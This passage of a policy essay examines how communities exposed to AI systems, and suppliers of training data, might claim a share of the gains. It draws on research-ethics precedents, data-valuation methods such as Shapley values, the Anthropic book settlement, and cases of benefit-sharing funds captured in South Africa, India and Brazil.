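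Organised workers whose jobs the technology threatened gained the most from the first permit. They could cause trouble for the deal, and they knew what they wanted. No one in the talks asked for anything on behalf of pedestrians. In 2025, Lurie also opened Market Street to Waymo, though the main road was otherwise closed to private cars, and presented the move as a way to revive the area.

### What does medical research owe the people it exposes?

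Medical research is the closest precedent, because trial participants take a risk so that researchers can learn something useful to other people. Trials also need an ethics committee's approval and normally the participants' consent, two safeguards that road users lack.

Under international guidelines in the 1990s, sponsors of trials in poor countries were supposed to make any successful product "reasonably available" to the population that hosted the research. In 2001 a group of researchers and ethicists, many of them from African countries, met in Malawi and concluded that this rule was too narrow. Many studies never lead to a product, in which case the rule gives the host population nothing. The rule also specifies the kind of benefit but not the amount, so a sponsor could earn a fortune and owe only access to a drug that few local people need.

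Their alternative, published in *Science* in 2002, is the fair benefits framework. It counts everything the host receives:

- care for participants during the trial
- jobs, training and clinics for the wider population while the trial runs
- a product, a share of revenue or rights in the invention afterwards

The host population then judges whether the whole package is fair. The framework also calls for a public record of past agreements, so that a village negotiating its first trial can see what other communities received. Before any of this, the study must address a local health problem, and its risks must be low or clearly outweighed by its benefits to participants.

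In the early 1990s, about 40,000 children in Thailand took part in a trial of a hepatitis A vaccine that was likely to be too expensive for the country's public health programme. Under the older rule, the trial looks exploitative. It could pass under the fair benefits framework, which also counts the hepatitis A and B vaccinations the children received and the improvements to local health services.

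The philosophers Alex John London and Kevin Zollman objected in 2010 that this turns research into an auction. If five towns could host a trial, the sponsor can choose the one that asks for the least, and each town knows it. The objection is even stronger for AI. Waymo can send its next hundred cars to any of 15 cities, and the towns that gave data-centre developers large tax breaks were competing in much the same way. A public record of agreements would help a city learn what other cities have negotiated, but it would not stop another city from accepting less.

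### After the trial

The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial begins, access to any treatment the trial finds beneficial and reasonably safe for participants who still need it afterwards. This duty does not depend on bargaining. The health system or the government may provide the treatment, and an ethics committee must approve any exception. The duty covers only participants, so their neighbours have no claim under it.

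This duty would often be cheap to meet for software. A drug company has to make another dose for each patient, while an AI company that has tested a diagnostic tool in ten clinics can leave it running for little more than the cost of computing and support. The clinics would need a working internet connection and someone to fix faults. It is harder to decide what "still need" means for a tool that a patient encounters in a single visit. A sensible rule would let the clinics that hosted the trial keep using the tool.

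In Majengo, a poor district of Nairobi, women's exposure to HIV led directly to a patent. From the mid-1980s, researchers from the universities of Nairobi and Manitoba followed sex workers there and found that a few remained uninfected despite years of contact with the virus. Scientists at Oxford and Nairobi studied the women's immune cells and used the results to design a vaccine. In 2000 Kenyan researchers protested that their British partners had applied for a patent without them, and the institutions then agreed to share the rights.

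The women were not a party to that agreement. They received free condoms, counselling and treatment for sexually transmitted infections, but no benefit tied to the vaccine's success. The vaccine produced weak immune responses in trials and its backers abandoned it, so a royalty would have paid nothing, and the women gained more from the care they received during the study.

### An AI trial in Nairobi

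In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, published a study of AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model. Penda mostly treats families with modest incomes, and the World Bank classifies Kenya as a lower-middle-income country. AI Consult checks the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and some clinicians had the tool while others did not.

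Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups.

The companies also learned that clinicians often left the most serious warnings unresolved at first, but did so less after Penda coached them and adjusted how it introduced the tool. Any company that sells AI to clinics would pay for that knowledge, which came from the routine appointments of people in Nairobi.

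The published account describes no payment to the patients and no stake for them, or for Penda, in what OpenAI might earn from medical products. During the study, patients whose clinician had the tool benefited from a second check on their diagnosis. This might be enough under the fair benefits standard, because the risk was low and the tool addressed a local problem. But that standard leaves the judgment to the host population, and no one asked Nairobi's patients as a group whether they thought the exchange was fair.

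### When can exposed people bargain?

The cases so far suggest that people exposed to AI deployment can bargain over it under four conditions. They must be identifiable, at least as a group. They, or someone acting for them, must be able to refuse. A single body must be able to speak for them, since a company cannot negotiate with every pedestrian. Finally, the company must need to deploy in that particular place.

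| System | Who is exposed | Who could refuse for them | Does the company need the place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in San Francisco | Everyone on the streets | State agencies, and the city on its own property | Yes, though it operates in 14 other cities |
| Diagnostic tool in public clinics | Patients of those clinics | The ministry or hospital that signs the contract | Often, if it needs patients to prove the tool works |
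| Face recognition bought by a city's police | People who pass the cameras | The council that approves the purchase | A little, as one customer among many |
| Private lender's scoring model | Loan applicants | No local body; a national regulator might | No |
| Chatbot released worldwide | Users, and anyone its answers affect | Only a government that blocks it | No |

People exposed to an AI system have the best chance of claiming a share when the system needs a local permit or a public contract, because an identified public body can then refuse it. The diagnostic tool is the most promising case. A hospital that tests a new system has something the developer lacks. The Cleveland Clinic is in this position with Piramidal, a start-up whose brain-wave model is on trial with the clinic's intensive-care neurologists. A hospital like this could ask for a lower price or a payment into a patient fund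 before it signs.

In San Francisco, the state holds most of the power to refuse robotaxis, while the city has the interest in a share of the benefits. The DMV can restrict the size of a fleet, but only where public safety requires it. Without new legislation, it cannot withhold a permit until Waymo pays into a fund for cyclists. The city can refuse only at places like the airport. Its transportation authority has proposed that operators pass through five stages, from tests with a safety driver to unrestricted service, and advance only if they do well on measures such as collision rates and interference with emergency crews. The authority presents this as a safety plan, but each stage would also be a natural point to agree terms for sharing benefits, if the state ever gave the city a vote.

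A chatbot meets almost none of the conditions. A person can decline to use it, but cannot stop an employer from using it to read job applications. A town council has nothing the developer wants. A national government has some leverage. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks, until OpenAI changed its privacy notices and age checks. A country with a large market could demand money in the same way, but a small, poor country that tried would probably lose the product.

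Mushkani and colleagues propose local AI councils and public audits. A council could represent people exposed to AI where no other body does, but they warn that participation without decision-making power is tokenism. A council that can advise a lender but cannot stop it from using its model has no more bargaining power than the applicants.

### A share of gains is different from compensation for harm

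In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million for her injuries. The thousands of other people who had walked past Cruise's cars received nothing, and they had no legal claim because they had not been injured.

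Insurance provides money for accident victims, and California requires driverless operators to show they can cover at least $5 million in damages. A share of gains does not depend on an accident, so a company that owes no damages could still owe a share to everyone exposed.

A deployment agreement should not limit injury claims. The Los Angeles coalition gave up certain legal claims in return for its benefits agreement, which was reasonable for objections to a building project. But if a city accepted a fund for cycle lanes and in exchange capped what an injured cyclist could recover, the most badly hurt people would lose compensation to fund a benefit for everyone else.

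### Does a share buy acceptance of danger?

The main objection to paying for exposure is that some risks should be reduced or banned, and payment makes it easier to leave them in place. No payment would make it acceptable for a driverless car to enter a construction zone where people are working. The objection is strongest for poor communities, which have more reason to accept a bad deal. If companies can get a community to tolerate an unsafe system by building a clinic, they will tend to test unsafe systems where clinics are most needed.

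Research ethics has a partial answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells ethics committees to treat payment to volunteers as a recruitment incentive, not as a benefit to weigh against a study's risks. A study must therefore be acceptable even if nobody were paid. The fair benefits framework likewise considers the benefits package only after the study has met its condition on risk. Regulators could do the same with AI. The DMV would ignore money when deciding whether Waymo may use freeways, and a separate rule would set what the company owes for operating where it is allowed.

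This answer depends on a competent regulator that does not receive the money. The DMV decides on permits and gets nothing from San Francisco's fare tax. The city's transport agency gets half of that tax, so it has a small financial interest in more driverless rides, but it cannot grant permits. If California gave its cities the power San Diego wants, a city could both approve the cars and tax their fares, and would then lose revenue whenever it restricted the fleet. Such a city should give the safety decision to officials whose budget does not depend on the tax.

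The reply mostly fails where no regulator can judge the system. A country without the staff to examine a diagnostic tool cannot complete the safety step, so only a benefits package would be left to negotiate. Refusing all payment would not make its patients safer, but the money would be better spent first on an independent test of the tool. Whether people see such payments as bribes is a separate empirical question, which researchers have studied mostly around energy projects.

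## How would the share be calculated?

Any payment rule has to set the value of the whole product, the share of that value due to the data or the exposure, and the portion of that share that belongs to one community. Multiplying the three gives the payment. The rooibos parties settled all three by negotiation, without measuring how much San and Khoi knowledge adds to the tea's value.

AI researchers have developed methods that measure how much each piece of training data contributes to a model by dividing the model's test score among the pieces. These methods don't determine how much money the score is worth, or how that money should be split between the data and the company's chips and engineers.

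### Two ways to value a dataset

Suppose a company trains a model on three datasets, A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, and a model trained on either or both scores 60 points on a test. C always adds 40 points, so a model trained on all three scores 100.

The leave-one-out value of a dataset is the number of points the model loses when the company retrains it without that dataset. A and B contain the same material, so removing only one of them doesn't lower the score. Removing C lowers it by 40 points. The values are therefore 0, 0 and 40, and the method credits nobody with the other 60 of the model's 100 points.

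The Shapley value, from game theory, also credits those 60 points. A dataset's Shapley value is the average number of points it contributes when the datasets are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
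| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The method is attractive for dividing money because the values add up to 100. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that no other method meets four conditions at once: a dataset that never adds anything gets nothing, datasets with equal effects get equal credit, the credits sum to the total, and credits from separate tests can be added together.

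The choice between the two methods matters a great deal to writers of ordinary web pages, who are in the position of A and B. Leave-one-out gives roughly what a company would offer each of them separately, since the company can do without either one. If the owners of A and B withdrew together, though, the score would fall by 60, which is the sum of their Shapley values. In this example, duplicate suppliers paid by Shapley value would receive what they could have demanded as a group.

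Shapley values also reward copying. If the owner of A submits a second copy under another name, there are three identical datasets worth 20 each. The owner of A now collects 40, and the owner of B drops from 30 to 20. A scheme that used Shapley values would have to remove duplicates first, which is hard because so much text on the web is reposted or lightly edited.

Someone also has to choose the test. On a test written entirely in English, Māori recordings would score close to zero however good they were. Because credits from separate tests can be added together, a scheme could use a separate test for each language and combine the results, but someone would still have to decide how much a point in Māori is worth compared with a point in English.

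### Can anyone do this for a large model?

An exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible combination of datasets. Three datasets have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut of adding the data piece by piece in a sample of random orders and stopping once further additions make almost no difference. That still requires many training runs. For large language models, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls the exact calculation infeasible.

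Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that need fewer runs. One method, datamodels, trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a regression that predicts a model's output from which examples it was trained on. TRAK treats a trained model as if it were linear, compresses the calculation, and averages over a few trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that TRAK comes close to datamodels in quality with much less computation.

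Wang and colleagues' method needs only the training run the company would do anyway. At each step of training, it checks whether an example pushed the model's parameters in a direction that improved its performance on the test, and it adds up these effects over the whole run. The most efficient version is about as fast as ordinary training. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, its estimate of the effect of a single step was usually off by less than 10 per cent, and a more careful version's by less than 4 per cent.

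They found that training texts still contributed substantially when the test text was a complete rewrite on the same topic, so a royalty that covered only word-for-word copying would leave out much of the data's contribution. General text contributed most early in training, and text close to the test's subject contributed most later. About 16 per cent of the material in a widely used, already filtered collection had a negative value, meaning it made the model worse. A scheme would probably not charge the people who wrote that material, but if it counts their contribution as zero, the remaining credits add up to more than the total and have to be scaled down.

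Estimates made without retraining are less dependable than these results suggest. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), they have often matched poorly with the results of actual retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies that found the same weakness in large language models, where an example's estimated influence can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. The first paper improves on existing methods, but it does so on a language model with 92 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The largest commercial models are thousands of times bigger.

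Checking an estimate is as expensive as measuring the data's effect directly, because both require retraining models. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the standard check is whether the estimates predict the behaviour of models retrained on random parts of the data. Nobody is likely to retrain a commercial model dozens of times to settle a royalty dispute. The method of Wang and colleagues also needs access to the model's parameters during training, so a community would have to trust the company's own figures.

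Calculating royalties for each answer, rather than for each model, takes still more computation. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) reports that in a large generative model, even one extra calculation of the kind used in training would be prohibitive for every user query, and proposes doing most of the work in advance. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists shortcuts that involve no training, including asking a language model to judge how valuable a text would be. Such a judgment may be good enough for a company deciding what to filter out, but a novelist whose royalty depended on it would have reason to object. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* makes a similar point about methods that only compare a model's answers with its training texts.

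If the claim belongs to groups, a benefit-sharing scheme could value a few dozen languages or types of source instead of billions of pages. Researchers could then train small models with and without each group's data and assume that each group contributes the same proportion to the large model. That assumption may be wrong, since a bigger model may learn much more from rare data than a small one does.

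### What do markets and courts pay?

Instead of measuring contribution, a scheme could base the share on prices that companies have paid for data, such as those in the News Corp and Reddit licences. These prices depend more on bargaining power than on contribution. A publisher with lawyers and a paywall can charge for articles that may add no more to a model than the same number of words from unpaid bloggers. The licences show what companies can afford, but a small community with no lawyer could not expect the same rate.

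The largest legal benchmark is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, to which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives every listed book an equal share of about $3,000, regardless of sales. By April, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books. After $122 million in legal fees and other costs, about $3,127 remains per claimed book, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). By default, an author whose publishing contract is still in force splits the payment equally with the publisher. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million.

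This figure reflects what might have been awarded at trial under American law, and the court pointed out that it is four times the usual minimum of $750 a book. It is not a price for training data, because the court had already ruled that the training itself was lawful. Anthropic also stated in the settlement that the two pirate collections were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

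The law also limited payment to books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated books, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The list of eligible books covers about one in fifteen of them, though some of the seven million were copies of the same title. A Kenyan novelist whose book was never registered receives nothing from the settlement but keeps the right to sue.

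The payment also covers only past use of the books. One class member objected that a single payment was not enough while Anthropic continued to profit from the books, Courthouse News reported. Others asked for a licensing scheme. The court replied that these requests went beyond the settlement. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, would go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

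A third benchmark is what the data would cost to replace. Kandpal and Raffel assume that people write 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. A 70,000-word novel would then cost $150 to write, about a twentieth of what the settlement pays for it. The assumptions are deliberately chosen to give a low estimate. Under the same assumptions, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, although its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce.

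Even at these rates, the text behind several recent models would have cost more than $10 billion. Kandpal and Raffel found that the data bill would have exceeded annual revenue at three of the ten companies they examined. Revenue has since grown so much that this objection to paying in advance no longer holds for the biggest developers. At its latest rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $10 billion in less than eight weeks.

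Replacement cost undervalues small languages because it depends on the quantity of words, not their scarcity. At $3.85 an hour, the speaking time in Maseno University's 51 hours of Dholuo recordings would cost less than $200. A company that needed Dholuo speech and had no other source would pay far more.

### How much is due to data at all?

None of these benchmarks separates the contribution of data from that of everything else a model needs. The Shapley value can be applied to this question too, but the result depends on how the inputs are grouped. Suppose a model needs data, computing power and engineers, and is worthless if any one is missing. Each input then gets a third of the value. If the company counts chips and electricity as separate inputs, the share for data falls to a quarter. Leave-one-out doesn't settle the division either, because removing any input destroys the whole value,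 so each could be credited with all of it.

Some people think data suppliers should get nothing. Kandpal and Raffel illustrate the argument with a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, uses it to speed up the employer's product, and earns a promotion. Few people would say the engineer owes the blogger part of the raise. The comparison works best for a single public post and is much weaker for recordings that a company could not have obtained without asking, because the company would normally pay for access to them.

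In practice, negotiators pick a number. The rates in the rooibos agreement, the HUGO statement and the Cali Fund are all low enough, at least in theory, for companies to tolerate, and none is based on a measurement of what the resource contributed.

### The Cali rates applied to an AI company

Anthropic would owe the Cali Fund money only if it used genetic data, but its accounts can be used to estimate what the fund's rates would raise from a large AI developer. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the second quarter it had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million. Its published adjusted margin, which excludes stock-based pay and certain charitable charges, fell from 19 per cent in the second quarter to 15 per cent in the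 third.

| Rule | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of revenue | $11.6 million | $17 million |
| 1% of operating profit | $9.7 million | Nothing |
| 1% of adjusted operating profit | About $22 million | About $25.5 million |

For the third quarter, a community that supplied 0.01 per cent of the data and was paid in proportion would get $1,700 under the revenue rule, nothing under the operating-profit rule and about $2,550 under the adjusted one.

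Accounting choices can decide whether a company owes anything. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion and owed $14 million. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, so a levy on net profit would have raised nothing that quarter even if the company had made a large operating profit.

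A group can also move profit between its own companies. Suppose an AI company's British branch makes $200 million in profit on $1 billion of services. The group then transfers the model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which charges the branch $180 million a year to use it. The branch's profit falls to $20 million, so a British levy of 1 per cent on profit raises $200,000 instead of $2 million. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the branch's revenue would still raise $1 million. Using the whole group's worldwide accounts avoids the problem, because payments between subsidiaries cancel out, but a single country may struggle to claim a share of profits made elsewhere.

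Revenue is harder to hide than profit but is a rougher measure of what a company can afford. A charge of 0.1 per cent of revenue takes a twentieth of the profit of a company with a 2 per cent margin, but only a five-hundredth if the margin is 50 per cent. Companies that lose money still pay, which helps contributors because the industry may go on reporting losses for years. AI revenue is also hard to separate out when a company adds AI to a search engine or an office program without charging separately for it. Someone would have to decide how much of the subscription or advertising revenue counts as AI revenue, and the company would know far more about this than the regulator.

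Neither base includes customers' gains. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan. Those savings are part of the model's value, but they lower the levy.

### The split rule

The third-quarter pool of $17 million could be divided in many ways. A language with 4.5 million speakers, about as many as Dholuo, might supply 0.01 per cent of the training data.

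| Rule for dividing $17 million | The language's share |
|---|---|
| In proportion to training data | $1,700 |
| Equally among the world's roughly 7,000 languages | About $2,400 |
| Half the pool shared equally by the 1,000 least represented languages | $8,500, if it is one of them |
| In proportion to speakers, in a world of 8.2 billion people | About $9,300 |

Paying by quantity of data ties payment to contribution, but it favours languages already well represented online, which is roughly the opposite of what advocates for small languages want. The other rules are closer to distributive fairness, as is the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft formula, which gives weight to poverty and biodiversity.

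An individual gets almost nothing under any of them. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, $10 billion pays for about 4.7 trillion words. If Anthropic had trained on that much text and divided the pool by word count, the author of a 70,000-word novel would earn about 25 cents for the quarter, or a dollar a year. The settlement makes a single payment of more than $3,000 to the same author and publisher.

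The rate affects the result more than the split does. At the third quarter's level of sales, the language in the table would get between $6,800 and $37,000 a year, depending on the rule for splitting the money. A levy of 1 per cent of revenue, ten times the Cali rate, would bring it $68,000 a year even under the least generous rule, perhaps enough to employ someone to record and transcribe speech. Multiplying the rate by ten would also cost Anthropic $680 million a year.

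### Why exposure is harder to price

Calculating a share for a cyclist who swerves around a driverless car would require two prices, one for the data the encounter produces and one for the risk to the cyclist. Waymo could in principle value the data as it would any other, by training its software without the San Francisco recordings and counting how many more mistakes it made elsewhere. Only Waymo could run that test, and no public rule requires it to.

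Residents don't sell the right to drive near them, so the risk has no market price. Economists usually estimate the value of such a risk from wages. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for jobs that add a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of dying, they receive $10 million in total and one of them is expected to die, which implies a value of $10 million per expected death. American regulators use figures of this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

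If a fleet of driverless cars raised each resident's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10 million, and an expected death were valued at $10 million, the company would owe each resident a dollar a year, or about $800,000 a year for all of San Francisco. As a rough guide, wage premiums suggest that a fair payment for a very small risk of death is small, and that a large payment needs some other justification. The company would owe nothing under this formula if the cars made the streets safer, as Waymo's own figures suggest they do.

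The method fits exposure poorly in other ways. Workers who take dangerous jobs have some idea of the danger, can leave, and may mind it less than others do. Pedestrians had no such choice, so they could reasonably ask for more than the workers accepted. Wages also depend on how rich people are, so the method, applied literally, would put a far lower price on the same risk in Nairobi than in San Francisco, making it cheapest to test AI on the poor. A single international figure would avoid that.

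Most harms from AI are not deaths. A wage premium for roofers doesn't measure the harm of being refused a loan by mistake or being watched by a camera on the way to work. Researchers could ask people how much money they would want for accepting such a system, but the answers would be guesses because they have little experience with it.

### Payments that need no valuation

When measurement is impossible or costs more than the sum at stake, a fixed amount may be the better choice. Flu vaccine makers already pay the World Health Organization a fixed yearly total, and nobody calculates what each virus contributed. An AI company could pay a set sum for each driverless mile or each patient visit in a trial. The amount would be easy to check and would be due even in years when the company lost money. Because the payment would not grow with the product, the contract should provide for a review every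 few years.

The book settlement is the best evidence that people will accept a flat payment. The administrator sent notice to 594,945 potential claimants. Only 350 opted out on time, for 1,802 books, and the court received 54 objections or comments. Many of those complained about the total or about who was excluded, and few about the equal payment per book. The settlement could pay per book because books have registration numbers and named owners. Kandpal and Raffel point out that most web pages have no machine-readable author information, so a flat payment per page would usually have no identifiable recipient. Paying a language community or an archive avoids that problem.

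Benefits can also be based on need. A clinic that took part in a trial might need a reliable internet connection, and a language group might need two years' salary for a transcriber. The cost of either is easy to find out, unlike the value of their data. But payment would no longer match contribution, so a community with exceptionally useful data would get no more than a neighbour with the same needs, and might have less reason to produce more.

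Benefits in kind cost a software company little. If it gives 1,000 teachers a subscription with a list price of $20 a month, it can report a benefit of $240,000 a year, though running the service may cost it far less. The teachers may gain more than the reported amount or, if the product handles their language badly, almost nothing. A contract should therefore specify quantities, such as hours of computing time or a maximum error rate in the community's dialect, rather than a dollar value. The community should also be able to choose money instead, because a free product can make it dependent on the supplier.

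Measurement is still worthwhile when one community is bargaining over one scarce dataset. A company whose speech model fails on a dialect, as one of Te Hiku's did, could adapt the model with and without the community's recordings and compare the errors. This takes far less computing than training a large model from scratch, and the difference would give both sides a figure to negotiate over. Because the company would run the test, the community would need a contractual right to have someone else repeat it.

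## Who speaks for the community, and who ends up with the money?

Once a company agrees to pay, someone has to sign for the community and someone has to hold the money. Capture happens when an official, a local elite, an intermediary or the paying company gains control of the agreement or its proceeds, even if nobody steals anything. By October 2025, India's biodiversity authority had passed on only about a quarter of the money it had collected, and Brazil's fund had paid communities less than a third of what it had earned in interest.

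### Four kinds of capture

The state captures the money when it collects a community's share and keeps it or spends it on its own departments. A local elite captures it when a chief or committee signs for people who never chose them. Elite capture can also happen in communities without a hierarchy. The San of southern Africa traditionally made decisions by consensus, but the leaders they needed to deal with outsiders became a new elite, which caused jealousy.

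A poor community can rarely negotiate without an intermediary, such as a lawyer, a charity or a research group. But the intermediary understands the contract better than its clients do, and it may keep its funding even if they gain nothing. The paying company can control the community's side of the negotiation by choosing whom it talks to or by funding them, as the developer of Atlantic Yards funded some of the groups that signed its agreement.

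These kinds of capture can occur together. Schwabe, a German drug company, makes a medicine from the root of a pelargonium that grows in South Africa and Lesotho. A community in the South African town of Alice challenged Schwabe's European patents and won. According to Wynberg's *Hot air over Hoodia*, the provincial government nevertheless gave a permit to local middlemen on condition that they supplied only Schwabe. National officials considered another that would send benefits to a handpicked chief, and neither plan involved the people who had won the case.

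### Hoodia: consent after the patent

The San signed their first benefit-sharing agreement in 2003, sixteen years before the rooibos deal. It covered hoodia, a succulent. In 1963 the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a South African state body, began testing edible wild plants so that the army would know which were safe. It included hoodia because colonial botanists had described how local people ate it to hold off hunger and thirst. In the mid-1990s the CSIR applied for a patent on the compounds in hoodia that suppress appetite. In 1998 it licensed them to Phytopharm, a small British company, which brought in Pfizer.

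Nobody consulted the San, and the CSIR told Phytopharm that they "no longer existed", although there were about 100,000 of them. Wynberg found the patent in 1997 and campaigned with Biowatch, a South African charity, until a British newspaper ran the story in 2001. She therefore took part in these events and also criticised the agreement that followed.

The bad publicity forced the CSIR to negotiate. Many San find the idea of owning life abhorrent, and the San could have challenged the patent on that ground, but their lawyer, Roger Chennells, thought they were too poor to act on that principle. They asked for a share instead. By then they could bargain over the price but not over whether the research should happen.

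The San first asked for 10 per cent of the CSIR's royalties, and the CSIR offered 3. They settled on 6 per cent of royalties and 8 per cent of milestone payments, which a licensee makes when a product passes agreed stages of development. Both percentages applied only to what the CSIR received. Public Eye's *The SAN CSIR ABS Agreement* (2006) puts the San's share at 0.03 to 1.2 per cent of net sales, or $30,000 to $1.2 million on sales of $100 million. In return, the San promised not to contest the patent, help a competitor, or ask Phytopharm or Pfizer for more money.

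### Who counted as San?

Three communities had founded the South African San Council only in November 2001. It also negotiated for the San of Namibia and Botswana, because the CSIR was reluctant to deal with foreign organisations. About 8,500 San lived in South Africa, 35,000 in Namibia and 55,000 in Botswana.

Deciding who should benefit was harder. Some San groups lived where hoodia does not grow and probably had not used it in living memory, while thousands of other people claimed San descent. After years of discussion, the San's regional organisation, WIMSA, decided that the heritage was indivisible and that all San should share it.

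Other peoples, including the Nama and the Damara, had also used hoodia. The San argued that they had known the plant first and had taught later arrivals about it. An early memorandum named the San and the CSIR as the primary parties, which kept everyone else out of the talks, but the final agreement required the San to share the money with any group that later proved a claim.

The San set up a trust to divide the income. The trust kept 25 per cent for its own costs and for WIMSA, and allotted 25 per cent to the San council in each of the three countries. Equal shares were simple, but they gave the San in South Africa about six and a half times as much per person as those in Botswana, and Angola's 4,500 San were left out.

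The trust made no payments to individuals. To receive money, a community had to have elected representatives and a constitution, submit a budget and show that it could account for its spending. The CSIR had a seat on the trust, and the government appointed a non-voting observer, according to *Indigenous group to share royalties*.

Chennells expected 12 million rand, about $1.6 million, within three or four years. In May 2005 the trust received its first R569,000. Pfizer had already dropped hoodia, and in 2008 its successor, Unilever, abandoned the plant over doubts about its safety and effectiveness. By 2010, Wynberg reports, the trust had received only $100,000, or about a dollar for each San person. Growers who sold hoodia powder outside the patent signed separate agreements with the San. The first brought in R176,000. The second, a levy of R24 a kilogram, had paid nothing by 2009, largely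 because the minister had not endorsed it.

Wynberg found that distributing even this much was immensely difficult and diverted energy from other needs. The trust's rules were a sensible defence against capture, but they were better suited to the millions the San expected than to the smaller sum they received.

### Where India's money went

Under Indian law, the national authority and the state biodiversity boards may keep 5 per cent of what companies pay. The other 95 per cent should go to local biodiversity committees or to the people who supplied the resource, according to Down To Earth's *Unwilling to share?* (2025). Through information requests, the magazine found that the national authority had passed on less than 27 per cent of its receipts since 2008.

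| Date | Collected by the national authority | Passed on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 2 billion rupees | 603 million rupees | 30% |
| October 2025 | Not given | Not given | Under 27% |
| December 2025 | 2.65 billion rupees | Over 1.27 billion rupees | 48% |
| September 2026 | Roughly 2.8 billion rupees (estimate) | Over 2 billion rupees | About 70% |

The first row comes from a parliamentary committee report, Lok Sabha's *Delay in laying the Annual Reports and Audited Accounts* (2024). The third comes from *Access and Benefit Sharing* by BIOFIN, a United Nations programme that supports the Indian scheme. The payments in the last row come from News On AIR's *NBA achieves milestone with over ₹200 crore ABS disbursements* (2026). The estimate of collections assumes that companies kept paying about 210 million rupees a year, the rate given in News On AIR's *NBA realises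 ₹21 crore from Access and Benefit Sharing* (2026).

The authority has clearly sped up, but "passed on" does not mean a village received the money. Much of the jump in late 2025 came from a single payment of 398 million rupees to Andhra Pradesh to protect red sanders, a valuable timber tree. The state's forest department got 384 million of it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NBA Releases ₹39.84 Crore To AP For Red Sanders Protection*. Payments linked to red sanders made up about four-fifths of everything the authority had paid out by December 2025, and at least 216 farmers received some of this money directly. Forest departments also have a claim because they guard and auction the wild trees, but funding their patrols is very different from giving a village a fund it controls.

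None of these totals separates local committees from state boards and forest departments. Payments to the committees seem to be small. In February 2026 more than 90 of them shared just over 4.5 million rupees, an average of about $550 each, according to News On AIR's *National Biodiversity Authority disburses over Rs 45 lakh to Biodiversity Committees* (2026). If the authority had divided everything it had collected by December 2025 equally among India's roughly 278,000 committees, each would have received about $106.

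In any case, many places had no working committee to use the money. The state auditor found that only 21 per cent of local bodies in Andhra Pradesh had formed one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP not providing funds for biodiversity*. In Karnataka, a former chairman of the state board said that its 6,000 committees had remained non-functional (Deccan Herald's *Biodiversity board mute spectator to violations, says former chairman*).

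State boards also collect money from Indian companies. In reply to information requests, Gujarat's board admitted that it had transferred none of this money to local committees, and it could not say how it had spent the money. A lawyer writes in NewsClick's *Where Does the Benefit Sharing Money in Gujarat go?* that the board counted 13,578 committees, but that people in villages on its list did not know they were members. The lawyer works for a campaigning organisation, but the most damaging statements come from the board itself.

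Tripura, a small state in the north-east, has done better. The Tripura Biodiversity Board's *Access and Benefit Sharing Agreement Data* (2025) records 7.05 million rupees paid to local committees over six years. In the four years for which the board also reports its receipts, the committees got about two-thirds of the money.

India's central government gave the national authority grants of 2.16 billion rupees between 2013 and 2023, slightly more than the authority had collected from companies by early 2024. The grants also pay for other conservation work, so not all of the money went to running the scheme. Because of the grants, the authority did not need to hold back the communities' money to pay its staff.

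### Brazil's unspent fund

Van Vooren and Gevrenova's figure of $315,000 for administering Brazil's benefit-sharing fund looks too high compared with the fund's accounts in FNRB's *Fundo Nacional para a Repartição de Benefícios* (2025).

| Brazil's fund, 2020 to May 2025 | Million reais |
|---|---|
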